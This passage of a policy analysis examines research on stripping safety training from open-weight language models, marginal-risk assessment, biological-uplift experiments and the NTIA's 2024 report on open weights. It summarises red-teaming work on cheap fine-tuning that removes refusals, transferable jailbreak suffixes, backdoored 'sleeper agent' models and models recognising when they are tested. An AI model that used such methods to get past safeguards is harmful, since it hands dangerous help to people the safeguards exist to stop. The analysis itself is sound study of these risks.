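| Early October | | Papers by Yang and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues |
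| 30 October | Biden signs the order | |
| 31 October | | Papers by Gade and colleagues and by Lermen and colleagues |
| November | | Paper by Zhan and colleagues |

Only two of the six studies were public before the signing, although Palisade's researchers had also described their work online earlier in October. *BadLlama*, by Gade and colleagues, is dated the day after the order. Because an order that instructs so many departments takes a long time to draft, a paper published three or four weeks before the signing could have affected a phrase but is unlikely to have put open weights on the agenda. Officials may have heard about unpublished results, but neither the definition nor section 4.6 cites any research, and neither Scharre nor Withers named a study when explaining them.

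The timing fits Harris's demonstration better. The demonstration came almost seven weeks before the order was signed, and it included a price and a named model. But Harris was addressing the Senate, and the order came from the White House. The sequence alone does not show that one led to the other. People who worked with these models also had simpler ways of learning that refusals were easy to remove, because unrestricted versions of several open-weight models were already on the internet.

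The studies did more to support the claim after the order was signed. In July, Bengio had spoken of cheap tuning in general terms, with a hypothetical troll as his example. His later written statement for Schumer's forums, which links to a document from November, said that people had removed Llama 2's protections with "a small effort and only a few hundred dollars". By then anyone who doubted this could read several papers on it. His figure fits the $800 that Harris had reported about as well as it fits Palisade's "under $200", so it is unclear whether he had the forum or the research in mind.

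## The marginal-risk reply and the studies of added harm

In September 2023 Zuckerberg told the closed Senate forum that anyone could find the weapon instructions that the altered Llama 2 gave on the internet. The safety-removal studies had not tested that claim. In February 2024, 25 researchers led by Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani set out what a proper test would have to include. Stanford HAI noted that their paper came out a week after NTIA asked the public more than 50 questions about open models. Other researchers had already begun running experiments with human participants instead of test questions, mainly on biological weapons, the danger that Amodei and Harris had raised in Washington.

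### Six steps for assessing added risk

Kapoor and colleagues came mostly from universities, but several worked at organisations that release, host or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. They had a stake in the answer, as Palisade's researchers did on the other side. They adapted their method from threat modelling, a practice in computer security of working out how an attacker would proceed and what stands in the way. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

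1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how.
2. Establish how much harm of this kind people already do without open models.
3. Describe the defences already in place, such as spam filters, laws and the moderation of online platforms.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using AI models themselves.
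6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, including any forecast of how models will improve.

A model with its refusals removed will write a persuasive scam email on request. But email services already filter messages, whether a person or a program wrote them, so the altered model adds harm only if it leads to more scam emails getting through and deceiving people. The safety-removal experiments establish only that an analyst cannot count an open-weight model's refusals among the defences.

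Kapoor and colleagues then chose one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked which steps it covered. They found six of the seven analyses incomplete.

| Kind of misuse | Evidence of added risk | Main gap in that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised scam emails | None | Whether the messages would get past existing filters |
| Malware | None | Comparison with web search or altered hosted models |
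| Disinformation | None | The cost of distribution, which probably exceeds the cost of writing |
| Biological weapons | None | Comparison with information already online |
| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | Direct comparison with hosted models and other technology |
| Sexual images of people without their consent | Partial | Comparison with hosted models and older tools such as Photoshop |
| Child sexual abuse material | Complete | None |

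Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it cannot show on its own that open models have increased the risk. They looked at only one study for each kind of misuse, so their verdict covers seven studies, not the whole literature.

The exception was a 2023 study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff. They measured a baseline, finding that less than 1% of the material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. They traced most of the computer-generated material to Stable Diffusion, the image generator in the senators' letter to Meta, and described how people had disabled its watermarks. They also explained that existing defences would struggle because police and moderators would have to pick out images of real victims from a growing number of realistic fakes.

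Kapoor and colleagues assessed two further cases themselves. They found considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people. Users can adapt an open image generator to a particular victim, people without technical skill can then use the adapted version, and several real incidents had already occurred. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had such tools, defenders can use the same models, and the researchers knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open one.

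The clearest evidence of added harm therefore concerns image generators, where weak built-in safeguards did matter. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had included filters against sexual images, but users easily got around them. The image itself is the harm, so someone with an unrestricted generator needs little else to hurt a victim. Building a weapon requires more than text, which gives defenders more places to intervene and makes the effect of an altered language model much harder to establish.

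### A worked example with invented numbers

The result of the fourth step depends on the baseline, meaning what attackers would use if the open model did not exist. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people a year seriously attempt some harmful act. With a search engine alone, 10 succeed. With a hosted model as well, 15 succeed, because refusals and monitoring block some but not all of its help. With an altered open-weight model, 18 succeed.

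| Baseline | Successes without the open model | Successes with the altered open model | Added by the open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 10 | 18 | 8 (80% more) |
| Search and a hosted model | 15 | 18 | 3 (20% more) |

An opponent of the release can correctly report an 80% increase, and a supporter can correctly report 20%. The relevant figure depends on the decision. If companies will keep selling the hosted model whatever happens to the weights, withholding the weights prevents three successes. The full increase of eight successes is relevant to the broader question of whether people should have such AI systems at all, and the hosted model accounts for five of the eight.

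Defences outside the model change both figures. If banks, suppliers or police stopped half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, whatever tool the attacker used, the open model would add 4 successes over search and 1.5 over the hosted model. A compliant assistant could also increase the number of attempts. If it encouraged another 500 people to try, 27 would succeed with the altered model.

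Even a reliable estimate of the added risk would not settle whether to release a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh that risk against the benefits of release and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. The decision also depends on severity, since three more epidemics would call for a different decision than three more successful frauds.

### What the experiments measured

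Three experiments had people use language models to plan biological attacks or practise related laboratory work. None compared success using a hosted model with success using an altered open-weight model, the comparison that matters most for a decision about release.

The exercise closest to the safety-removal studies was by Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. The team, mainly from MIT and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, told 17 people, whose knowledge of biology ranged from none to graduate level, to pose as terrorists seeking the virus behind a historical pandemic. The researchers chose that virus because they thought it unlikely to cause another pandemic. Each participant put openly malicious questions to two versions of the largest Llama 2: Meta's chat model and a version based on an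 "uncensored" model that outside developers had published. The original refused almost every such request, and the altered model answered nearly all of them. After one to three hours, no participant had gathered enough information to obtain the virus, though one came very close.

All the participants had both models and web search. Because no group was limited to the internet, the exercise could not show how much the altered model added to what they would have found anyway, so Kapoor and colleagues counted it as offering no evidence of marginal risk. The researchers' follow-up test also made the model look more useful than it would be to a novice. They had mapped the possible routes in advance, and when participants missed a piece of information, the researchers asked the altered model for it and got it every time, but a novice would not know which question to ask.

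Gopal and colleagues also found that the original model could supply the same information to a user who jailbroke it, so removing the refusals saved effort but added no knowledge. They argued that a model makes complex material easier to understand and helps people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". In the worked example, this is the claim that more people would try, which experiments that assign people to attempt a task cannot test. The researchers did not claim that language models contain information that people cannot get elsewhere. They also thought that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the point where open release does more harm than good, and their warning was about future models.

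*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest), published in January 2024 by RAND, a US policy research organisation, included the missing control group. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023, which RAND did not name. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan. Eight experts in biology and security scored the plans for feasibility from 1 to 9.

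The internet-only teams averaged 3.52, compared with 3.30 for the teams with a model, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64). No plan counted as satisfactory. But 12 teams are too few to reliably detect a modest effect. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of roughly one point either way, so the models could have raised scores by up to about 0.8 points or lowered them by up to 1.2. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned against treating the findings as conclusive. The experiment also did not test whether anyone could carry out a written plan.

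Both models had their safeguards in place, which limits what the result implies about altered models. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. An altered version would have answered them. The teams with the other model found that it refused less often, and one team said it could easily get around the safeguards. Yet these teams had the lowest average score, 2.96, and some complained of the time they spent checking the model's answers. There were too few teams to rank the two models, but the scores give little reason to think that refusals held the teams back.

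RAND also added a team skilled at jailbreaking, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attributed this to the team's careful reading of scientific papers. Only four experts scored its plan, and they skipped the joint discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested laboratory work itself. They recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, who spent up to eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that modelled the production of a virus without using a dangerous one. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading hosted models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters companies use to block dangerous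 requests, so they were closer to an unrestricted model than RAND's were. The staff assessing the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The model users did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant across all participants. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

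The trial was the largest of its kind. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The result is stronger evidence against a very large effect than it is evidence that the effect is zero.

The trial is most useful as a rough ceiling on how much open-weight models could help novices. An open model no more capable than the hosted models in the trial would probably have helped these participants no more than the hosted models did, even with its refusals removed. The ceiling applies to inexperienced people using the models of mid-2025 in a laboratory that supplied the equipment and materials. Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as a worst case, because newer biology models make fewer errors and users will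 become more skilled.

RAND has published a more alarming assessment since its 2024 study. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Some of their evidence is historical, including the case of a Norwegian extremist who managed complex chemical work to make an explosive. The laboratory trial offers them some support, because 55% of the novices without a model mastered one basic technique that the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But the more people can do with search alone, the less a model can add. The total danger is then greater, and an open model causes a smaller share of it.

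### The rising baseline

Marginal risk has become the usual standard in the debate, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus in its favour. However, Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with the baselines needed to measure marginal risk.

The standard also has a weakness, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 in 1,000 attempts succeed with search alone, and that four open models are then released in turn, each adding 2 successes per 1,000. A regulator who objects only to increases of 5 or more would approve all four. Together they would raise the number of successes from 10 to 18, an increase the regulator would have refused from a single model.

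OpenAI's assessment of its first gpt-oss models in August 2025 shows how developers use such a baseline. The company explained in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that it gave more weight than in earlier releases to how the models changed harmful capability relative to existing technology, because it could do little about an open model after release. It compared its models with DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3, among others. The comparison was reasonable, since an attacker could already download all three, but the next developer can include gpt-oss in its own baseline.

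Supporters of the standard can reply that the baseline rises because earlier models are already available. Once the third model is in circulation, refusing the fourth prevents two successes and gives up all the fourth model's benefits. Blaming its developer for all eight successes would not take the earlier models out of circulation. Defences can also improve between releases, partly with the help of the new models.

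This is a good reply to a question about one release, but it does not settle what rule should govern all of them. For a general rule, it makes sense to compare a world with the whole series of releases to a world without it. Kapoor and colleagues' method allows this, since they say analysts may use hypothetical baselines as well as present conditions. A regulator could fix the baseline at a certain date, or limit what any released model may enable. Tse and colleagues propose the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones. That would catch a sudden jump in capability, but it would not stop a gradual climb, because the best closed models keep improving too.

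### Evidence that arrives after release

A demand for evidence of added harm can be impossible to meet in time. The evidence on fake sexual images became convincing because the images had already harmed people. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that preventing the spread of the generators was by then generally not feasible, since many run on a phone or a laptop. They considered it more practical to act against versions adapted for making such images and against distribution of the images.

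Hosted models offer a partial solution. The most capable models usually appear in hosted form first, so researchers can use them to estimate what open models will soon be able to do, but this leaves little time. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out about six months later, in February 2026, while *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts the lag between closed and open models at 6 to 12 months. The paper still describes the risk that open models add as unclear. Testing before release is also becoming harder because, as Tse and colleagues point out, leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

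Since evidence may come late, people have to decide what to do without it. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to fund independent research first and consider further measures if it shows a significant added risk. Gopal and colleagues would act earlier by making developers liable. A developer that released a model's weights, or failed to secure them, would have to carry insurance and pay for any catastrophe above a set threshold, whoever caused it. They expect insurers to charge more for dangerous models, so no regulator would have to prove the risk in advance. But insurers would face the same lack of evidence when setting the price, and a pandemic could cost more than any insurer can pay.

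Waiting for clear evidence of harm is a reasonable policy for scams and most software flaws, where defenders can learn from early cases. It is a poor policy for a weapon that could kill millions, because the first clear evidence might be an attack. RAND researchers counted 36 biological attacks among roughly 210,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, with a median death toll of zero. The low number does not settle the matter, because biological attacks could be rare either because they are very hard to carry out, as the researchers suggest, or because attackers have lacked the kind of help that a better model might give.

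### How much safer hosted models are

The comparison with hosted models assumes that their safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against taking this for granted, citing the fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo by Qi and colleagues. In the worked example, if attackers could remove the hosted model's refusals through the company's own fine-tuning service, they might succeed 17 times with it instead of 15, and the open model would add one success instead of three. Once the operator blocked this method, the number would fall back towards 15. The advantage of hosting therefore depends on how well the operator detects misuse, which varies with the kind of misuse.

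A company hosting a model cannot easily tell whether a software security question comes from a defender or an attacker, because both may ask the same thing. Kapoor and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same flawed code, and both models identified the flaw. An openly malicious request for a weapon is much easier to block, so hosting should offer more protection against such requests.

Gomes goes further and argues that restricting open models without providing supervised alternatives would push people towards informal channels and foreign providers, where nobody monitors them. The evidence Gomes offers concerns other restrictions, and includes the smuggling of at least $160 million of export-controlled AI chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that their staff used prohibited AI tools. Both suggest that people evade controls on AI, but neither measures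 how many attackers would switch to an unmonitored model or how many would give up.

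## The NTIA inquiry of 2024: comments, citations and conclusion

Executive Order 14110 asked for advice on the risks and benefits of widely available model weights. NTIA consulted the public in spring 2024 and reported in July. It accepted that people can strip the safeguards from a released model, but it adopted marginal risk, the harm that open release adds, as its standard. It advised the government not to restrict weights for the time being.

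### The request for comment

On 26 February 2024 NTIA asked for public comment in a Federal Register notice, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The replies are in public docket NTIA-2023-0009. Commenters had until 27 March, which was too little time for new experiments, so they had to argue from existing research.

The NTIA did not directly mention the removal of safeguards in its notice, although the executive order had named it as a security risk. It wrote that wide availability and the shrinking amount of computing needed for fine-tuning together give malicious people opportunities to do harm. For this claim it cited a December 2023 report by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, and none of the safety-removal studies. It cited Seger and colleagues, who had argued for restricting more capable models, but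 only on the benefits of sharing access.

The only experiment on safeguards in the notice concerned a different kind of attack, one that leaves a model's weights unchanged. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) generated text that makes a model answer objectionable requests when a user adds it to a prompt. The text worked on open-weight models such as Llama 2 and on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, whose weights are not public. Officials used the paper to illustrate an argument that open-weight models help attackers break hosted ones because developers train both on similar data.

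That result can support opposite conclusions. If attackers can develop attack text on an open-weight model and then use it against hosted ones, releasing weights also weakens the safeguards of other companies' products. But if hosted models' refusals are so easy to bypass, they are a weaker baseline, and an open-weight model adds less harm by comparison.

Some questions in the Federal Register notice were relevant to safety removal. Officials asked whether effective safeguards exist for models whose weights are already widely available, and what the prospects are for better ones. They asked whether anyone can regain control of weights after release, what that would cost and how reliably it would work. They also asked the marginal-risk question, which is how the security risks compare with those of closed models and of other software and information systems. NTIA officials already knew the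 Stanford group's work, since they cited a December 2023 brief by Bommasani and colleagues on the value of outside expert scrutiny.

### How commenters used the removal finding

NTIA received 332 comments and held two public events, according to its report on the inquiry, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency quoted dozens of the comments in its endnotes, and commenters who accepted the same finding used it in quite different ways.

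Some commenters warned that users could remove the safeguards from open-weight models. The risk researcher Anthony Barrett called these models "unsecured" and wrote that they pose unique risks because people can remove the developer's safeguards relatively easily. He thought independent researchers could have protected access to models without anyone publishing the weights. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, described how hostile users could remove built-in safety features and then produce disinformation, harmful images and abusive language at scale.

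The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted that less than a month after the release of Evo, an AI model that works with DNA, the model had been fine-tuned on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The centre concluded that when weights are public, a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability "is far from final". Safety removal exposes abilities that a model already has, but the Evo case suggests that outsiders can also add new ones, as the executive order's clause about easy modification had anticipated.

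Others argued for caution on grounds that have little to do with removal. OpenAI described how it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that this would have been impossible if it had released the weights, because the hackers could have run the models on their own machines. NTIA also inferred from the hackers' use of hosted models that adversaries may choose them even when open ones are available. CNAS, the Washington think tank whose researchers had commented on the executive order, told the agency that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to build their own models with similar performance. A laboratory that copies the design does not need to remove the refusals trained into Meta's models.

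NTIA quoted 17 comments in a single endnote to support judging open models by their marginal risk. Meta and a Stanford-led group under Bommasani wanted open models compared with closed models and earlier technologies. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, also wanted them compared with smaller models that carry similar risks but are much harder to control. This last comparison makes restriction harder to justify, because a rule that held back only the largest models would leave the smaller ones for anyone to alter.

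These commenters agreed more on the method than on the result. BSA, a software trade association, said officials should consider specific policies only once they understood the marginal risk better. GitHub, which hosts software and AI projects, went further and said the available evidence did not justify restrictions. The data company Databricks thought the benefits substantially outweighed the marginal risks and that developers should be free to release weights "even at the frontier level".

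Seventeen of 332 comments are too few to prove a consensus, and many came from companies, trade associations and advocacy groups with an interest in open models. OpenAI, which sells access to hosted models, had the opposite interest. But the Johns Hopkins centre, which had given the warning about Evo, also asked for a comparison with earlier technologies and cited Kapoor and colleagues. No commenter denied, in the 17 quotations, that people can remove a model's safeguards. Caleb Withers of CNAS had hoped in 2023 that the consultation would show which disagreements mattered. On this evidence, commenters disagreed about how much harm follows from removal and what to compare that harm with.

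### The removal research in the endnotes

NTIA treated it as established that safeguards can be removed, but it cited little of the research showing this. The first 200 of its report's 286 endnotes cover everything the agency wrote on risks to public safety, national security and society. They include two of the six studies from 2023 and 2024, by Gade and colleagues on Llama 2 and by Zhan and colleagues on GPT-4. They omit the studies by Yang, Qi and Lermen and their colleagues, although all three were public by the end of October 2023. Volkov's *Badllama 3* did not come out until July 2024, the same month as NTIA's report.

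NTIA stated the finding most plainly in its background chapter, where it wrote that hostile users can remove safeguards from open models by fine-tuning and then share the result freely, which limits the value of the developer's precautions. Neither of the two sources it cited for this is a study of safety removal. One is a March 2023 story in The Verge about the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model. That model had no safety training to remove, so the story can support only the point about sharing.

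The other is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), who trained models to behave badly under certain conditions and found that safety training failed to correct them. Their main result concerns how hard bad behaviour is to remove, which is nearly the reverse of the claim it is cited to support. The paper is still loosely relevant because it shows that a person who controls a model's training can give it lasting harmful behaviour.

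The chapter on public safety contains better evidence. NTIA wrote there that open weights let a wider range of people use a model's abilities and build more dangerous systems from it. In an endnote to that sentence, citing Gade and colleagues, it added that the safety training could be removed from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping the model's performance. In the main text, NTIA described removal as much easier than training a new model but gave no price.

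The agency cited Gade and colleagues again, along with Seger and colleagues, for the claim that direct access to weights allows people to remove safety features. Its third source, a 2005 article comparing the security of open-source and proprietary software, was much too old to cover language models. NTIA's examples of safety features are also a poor fit: content filters, lists of forbidden words and topics, and measures that block attempts to get around them. Developers usually run such filters as separate software around a model, and someone who downloads the weights can simply leave them out. Gade and colleagues had shown something more significant, that people can also undo refusals trained into the weights.

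In discussing hosted models, the agency cited Zhan and colleagues twice, both times to acknowledge that users can get around safeguards by fine-tuning a model through the company's own service. It also claimed that an operator's countermeasures "do not reliably work" when the weights are widely available, but for this it cited only Seger and colleagues, whose paper analyzes the arguments for and against release. The passage therefore cited no experiment to support the contrast between hosted and open-weight models, on which much of the fragility argument depends. The reasoning is still sound, because an operator can screen only the data that passes through its own service.

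Several other remarks about removal had weak support or none:

- On discrimination, NTIA wrote that people can fine-tune away the safeguards that reduce biased output, and attached no source to the sentence.
- On loss of human control, it wrote that people can remove "superficial safeguards" from open models, again with no source for that particular point. It added that the AI systems of 2024 lacked the abilities needed for such harm.
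- On disinformation, it wrote that there was evidence of people already using open models to create it, and cited Access Now's comment. The passage it quoted describes what hostile users could do, not anything they had done.
- On the benefits of openness, it wrote that accessible weights help regulators and independent researchers oversee AI, and supported this with Barrett's warning that people can easily remove safeguards.

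In its February request for comment, NTIA cited the paper by Zou and colleagues as an example of the danger that open models pose to hosted ones. In its July report, the agency instead cited the paper twice as an example of research that open weights make possible. The paper's findings apply beyond the models the researchers worked on, which is a reason both to value such research and to worry about it. NTIA kept the warning in another endnote of the report, citing Seger and colleagues for the point that a jailbreak developed for Llama 2 also works on GPT-4 and Claude.

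These lapses do not undermine NTIA's claim that safeguards can be removed, since it could have replaced every weak citation with a published experiment. Omitting Qi and colleagues mattered more, because they had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. NTIA described customisation as a way to improve safety, giving the example of a company that builds a therapy chatbot and adds filters for harmful mental health advice. It did not consider that the company might weaken the model's original safeguards without noticing. The closest it came was citing *Self-Destructing Models*, a paper on making harmful uses more difficult. That paper's first author, Peter Henderson, had also worked on the study by Qi and colleagues.

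### Three tests for marginal risk

NTIA set three conditions that a risk must meet before it counts as marginal:

1. Dual-use models with widely available weights pose more of the risk than dual-use models without them.
2. Dual-use models pose more of it than technologies outside AI, such as search engines, and than AI models outside the executive order's definition, which the agency took to exclude models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
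3. The risk comes from models whose weights will become widely available in future, over and above those already released.

The agency applied the same conditions to benefits, so supporters of open release also had to show that openness brings something that hosted models, older technology and existing weights do not. It said the test was meant to avoid rules that treat open models more strictly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

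The removal finding partly meets the condition about hosted models. NTIA accepted that direct access to weights makes safeguards easier to circumvent. But users can remove refusals on hosted models too, and nobody had measured how much harm the operators prevent by responding when this happens. NTIA wrote that it was unclear how the risk of jailbreaking future hosted models for help with weapons would compare with the risk of modifying open ones. It expected the answer to depend on model size, system type and user skill.

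The comparison with search engines was a larger obstacle. An altered model may answer every request about weapons and still tell the user nothing new. NTIA wrote that no current model, proprietary or open, offered uplift on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tasks beyond the information on the internet. Its evidence did not support so strong a claim. The endnote cites no supporting study, only a possible counterexample, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Earlier in the same discussion, the agency had said it was unclear how the information from open models compares with what people can find through closed models and search engines. It also warned that past evaluations might not have covered every model. The main evidence it cited nearby was RAND's experiment, which was too small to settle the question.

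"Unclear" was the better description, and it would have led to the same conclusion, because an unknown amount of added harm does not satisfy the condition either. The agency was more consistent on cyberattacks. It thought attackers might gain most in the near term from deceptive messages, but it called the marginal risk of open models uncertain, since free hacking tools already exist and attackers may not bother to switch.

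The part of the second condition that concerns smaller models left some of the models used in removal research outside the inquiry. Qi and colleagues had altered the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and one of Volkov's two models had 8 billion parameters, both below the threshold. Yet NTIA itself pointed out that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks, so a more capable model could fall outside the inquiry while a less capable one stayed inside it.

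The same threshold excluded most of the models behind the clearest harm. NTIA found that open models had increased the marginal risk of computer-generated child sexual abuse material and of sexual images made without people's consent, compared with both closed models and existing technology. The evidence came mostly from open image generators far too small to qualify, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has 860 million parameters. The agency acknowledged that it was extrapolating from models outside its remit, and it later cited this as an argument against restriction, because a rule for dual-use models would not cover the generators that people were already using.

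Removal studies provide the least evidence on the condition about future releases. Researchers had altered models that were already public, and withholding the next model would not take those out of circulation. People could probably strip the safeguards from the next model too, but a study of Llama 2 cannot show what its successor could do without them. NTIA made a similar point about nearly all research on these models, which it considered useful as a baseline but of little help in measuring the effect of a future release.

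The finding was not enough to justify restriction, even though the agency accepted it. All three conditions concern the size of a harm relative to something else, whereas the removal studies measured the cost of obtaining a compliant model. The $200 price would be the same no matter how harmful the model's answers were.

NTIA cautioned that its approach did not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model merely because equally unsafe systems already existed. But the condition on future releases incorporates the rising baseline, and the agency offered no rule to counter that. It said only that the condition matters most for policies that would restrict weights.

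### What NTIA concluded

The agency compared three approaches. The government could restrict the weights of certain dual-use models, it could monitor the field and build the capacity to respond, or it could accept or actively promote openness.

NTIA saw some value in restricting particular models, such as those trained on biological data, and in keeping the most advanced weights from rival countries. But it thought restrictions could slow research, including safety research, and push investment and talent abroad. Other countries could release similar models whatever the United States did. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software. Narrow restrictions would have fewer drawbacks than broad ones, but a badly drawn rule might miss important risks.

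NTIA rejected a hands-off policy because the government would then learn too little about new dangers, and a model that created new biological or cyber risks would be available to everyone from foreign states to amateurs. Subsidies for openness might make those risks worse. Monitoring would be expensive for the government, burden small companies and require disclosures that might expose commercial secrets. NTIA still preferred monitoring because it would give officials time to build up staff and knowledge while people went on using open models.

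NTIA found the evidence insufficient to determine definitively either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that "restrictions will never be appropriate in the future". It was also undecided about whether open models, overall, posed more marginal risks than benefits. It advised that the government should not restrict the wide availability of weights "at this time" but should keep the option of doing so later for certain classes of model.

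NTIA's finding about the evidence is even-handed, but its advice cannot be, because any policy made under uncertainty puts the risk of error on someone. Under NTIA's approach, the weights stay available until the government can show that the risks sufficiently outweigh the benefits. NTIA argued that a ban would cut off evidence the government needed and keep researchers, regulators and companies from learning about the technology. That is a good argument for models whose worst effects are limited and visible, but it is weaker for a model that could enable a catastrophe, because the government can restrict that model only until its developer publishes the weights.

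The NTIA's conclusions gave neither side everything it had asked for. The agency largely agreed with GitHub that the evidence did not support restrictions, but it did not accept Databricks's claim that the benefits of open release plainly outweighed the risks. It set a standard of evidence that safety-removal experiments cannot meet on their own, which favored supporters of open release. For those who wanted caution, it acknowledged that safeguards on released models can be removed, recommended testing some models before release, and declined to rule out restrictions.

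### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it

NTIA recommended a three-step cycle and admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

Evidence collection starts with closed models, whose abilities the agency regarded as a good indication of what open models would be able to do later. The agency therefore wanted the government to encourage audits of certain closed models, especially those that outperformed the best open ones, and to require audits where the government had the authority. The agency expected the new US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to help by testing leading models before and after deployment.

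The agency recommended criteria for deciding which dual-use models should be tested before their developers release the weights, with the results made public as far as possible. The fragility argument supports this recommendation more directly than the others.

NTIA also proposed that officials keep a portfolio of possible risks, including unlikely ones. Each risk would have indicators to watch, with thresholds, and possible responses. The indicators could be technical, such as an AI system's ability to act in the physical world, or social, such as how many people use it or how easily they can buy certain materials. Officials would also weigh benefits when setting the thresholds.

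Evaluating the evidence depends on what the agency called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model acquiring an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Commenters disagreed about its length. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about 18 months. Unlearn.AI, a company, estimated six months to a year. Stability AI pointed out that Llama 2 had come to rival OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in about eight months. Meta replied that nobody could give a general estimate.

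A short runway leaves little time to gather the evidence needed to assess marginal risk. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices took about eight months from laboratory work to published results. If a similar trial began the day a closed model appeared, officials would have about four months to study the results and write a rule on a 12-month runway, and no time on an eight-month one. The government would then have to decide on faster and weaker evidence, or accept that it could act only on the model after next.

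The agency also wanted better ways to choose which models to watch. It regarded the number of parameters and the amount of computing used in training as rough first filters that would become outdated. The other factors it listed included the training data, the range of tasks a model can perform, its results on particular tests, and the number of people who use it or are affected by it. A definition based on these factors could include the small models that the 10-billion-parameter threshold left out.

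NTIA said the government should consider intervening once a risk had crossed its threshold, so that the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. The government could then ban all distribution of a model, including access through a hosted service, or ban only the release of weights. Platforms that host models might have to take down restricted weights or limit access to them. NTIA named export-control law and new legislation as possible bases for such rules but did not examine the legal questions in detail. It warned that restrictions on models would depend heavily on cooperation with other countries.

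In many cases NTIA expected the best remedy to lie outside the model. If a model helped people make dangerous objects, the government could control the materials. Better email filters could stop deceptive messages, and online platforms could remove abusive images. Kapoor and colleagues apply the same reasoning when they ask what defences already protect people from misuse of a model. Alongside the monitoring, NTIA recommended continued support for open models through research funding, possible subsidies and international diplomacy.

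### The agency's example of a decision

In an appendix, NTIA gave an example of how an agency might decide when to act on the risk that AI models allow more people to create a weapon. Officials would ask how much education a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help, and how easily that person can get the materials. Based on the answers, they could restrict access to certain models, restrict access to materials, or control the fine-tuning of hosted models on sensitive data, such as biology or chemistry data.

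| Where a person can get the materials | Average person can make the weapon | Needs a relevant bachelor's degree, or is a skilled hobbyist | Needs a relevant master's degree | Needs a relevant doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Materials |
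| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | No action |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

The agency stressed that the table illustrated a way of deciding and that experts would have to set the real thresholds. A model's refusal rate matters little in the table, because officials would restrict a model based on who could build a weapon with it. If only people with doctorates could build one, officials would restrict the materials, control the fine-tuning of hosted models or do nothing, even if anyone could remove the model's safeguards in a minute.

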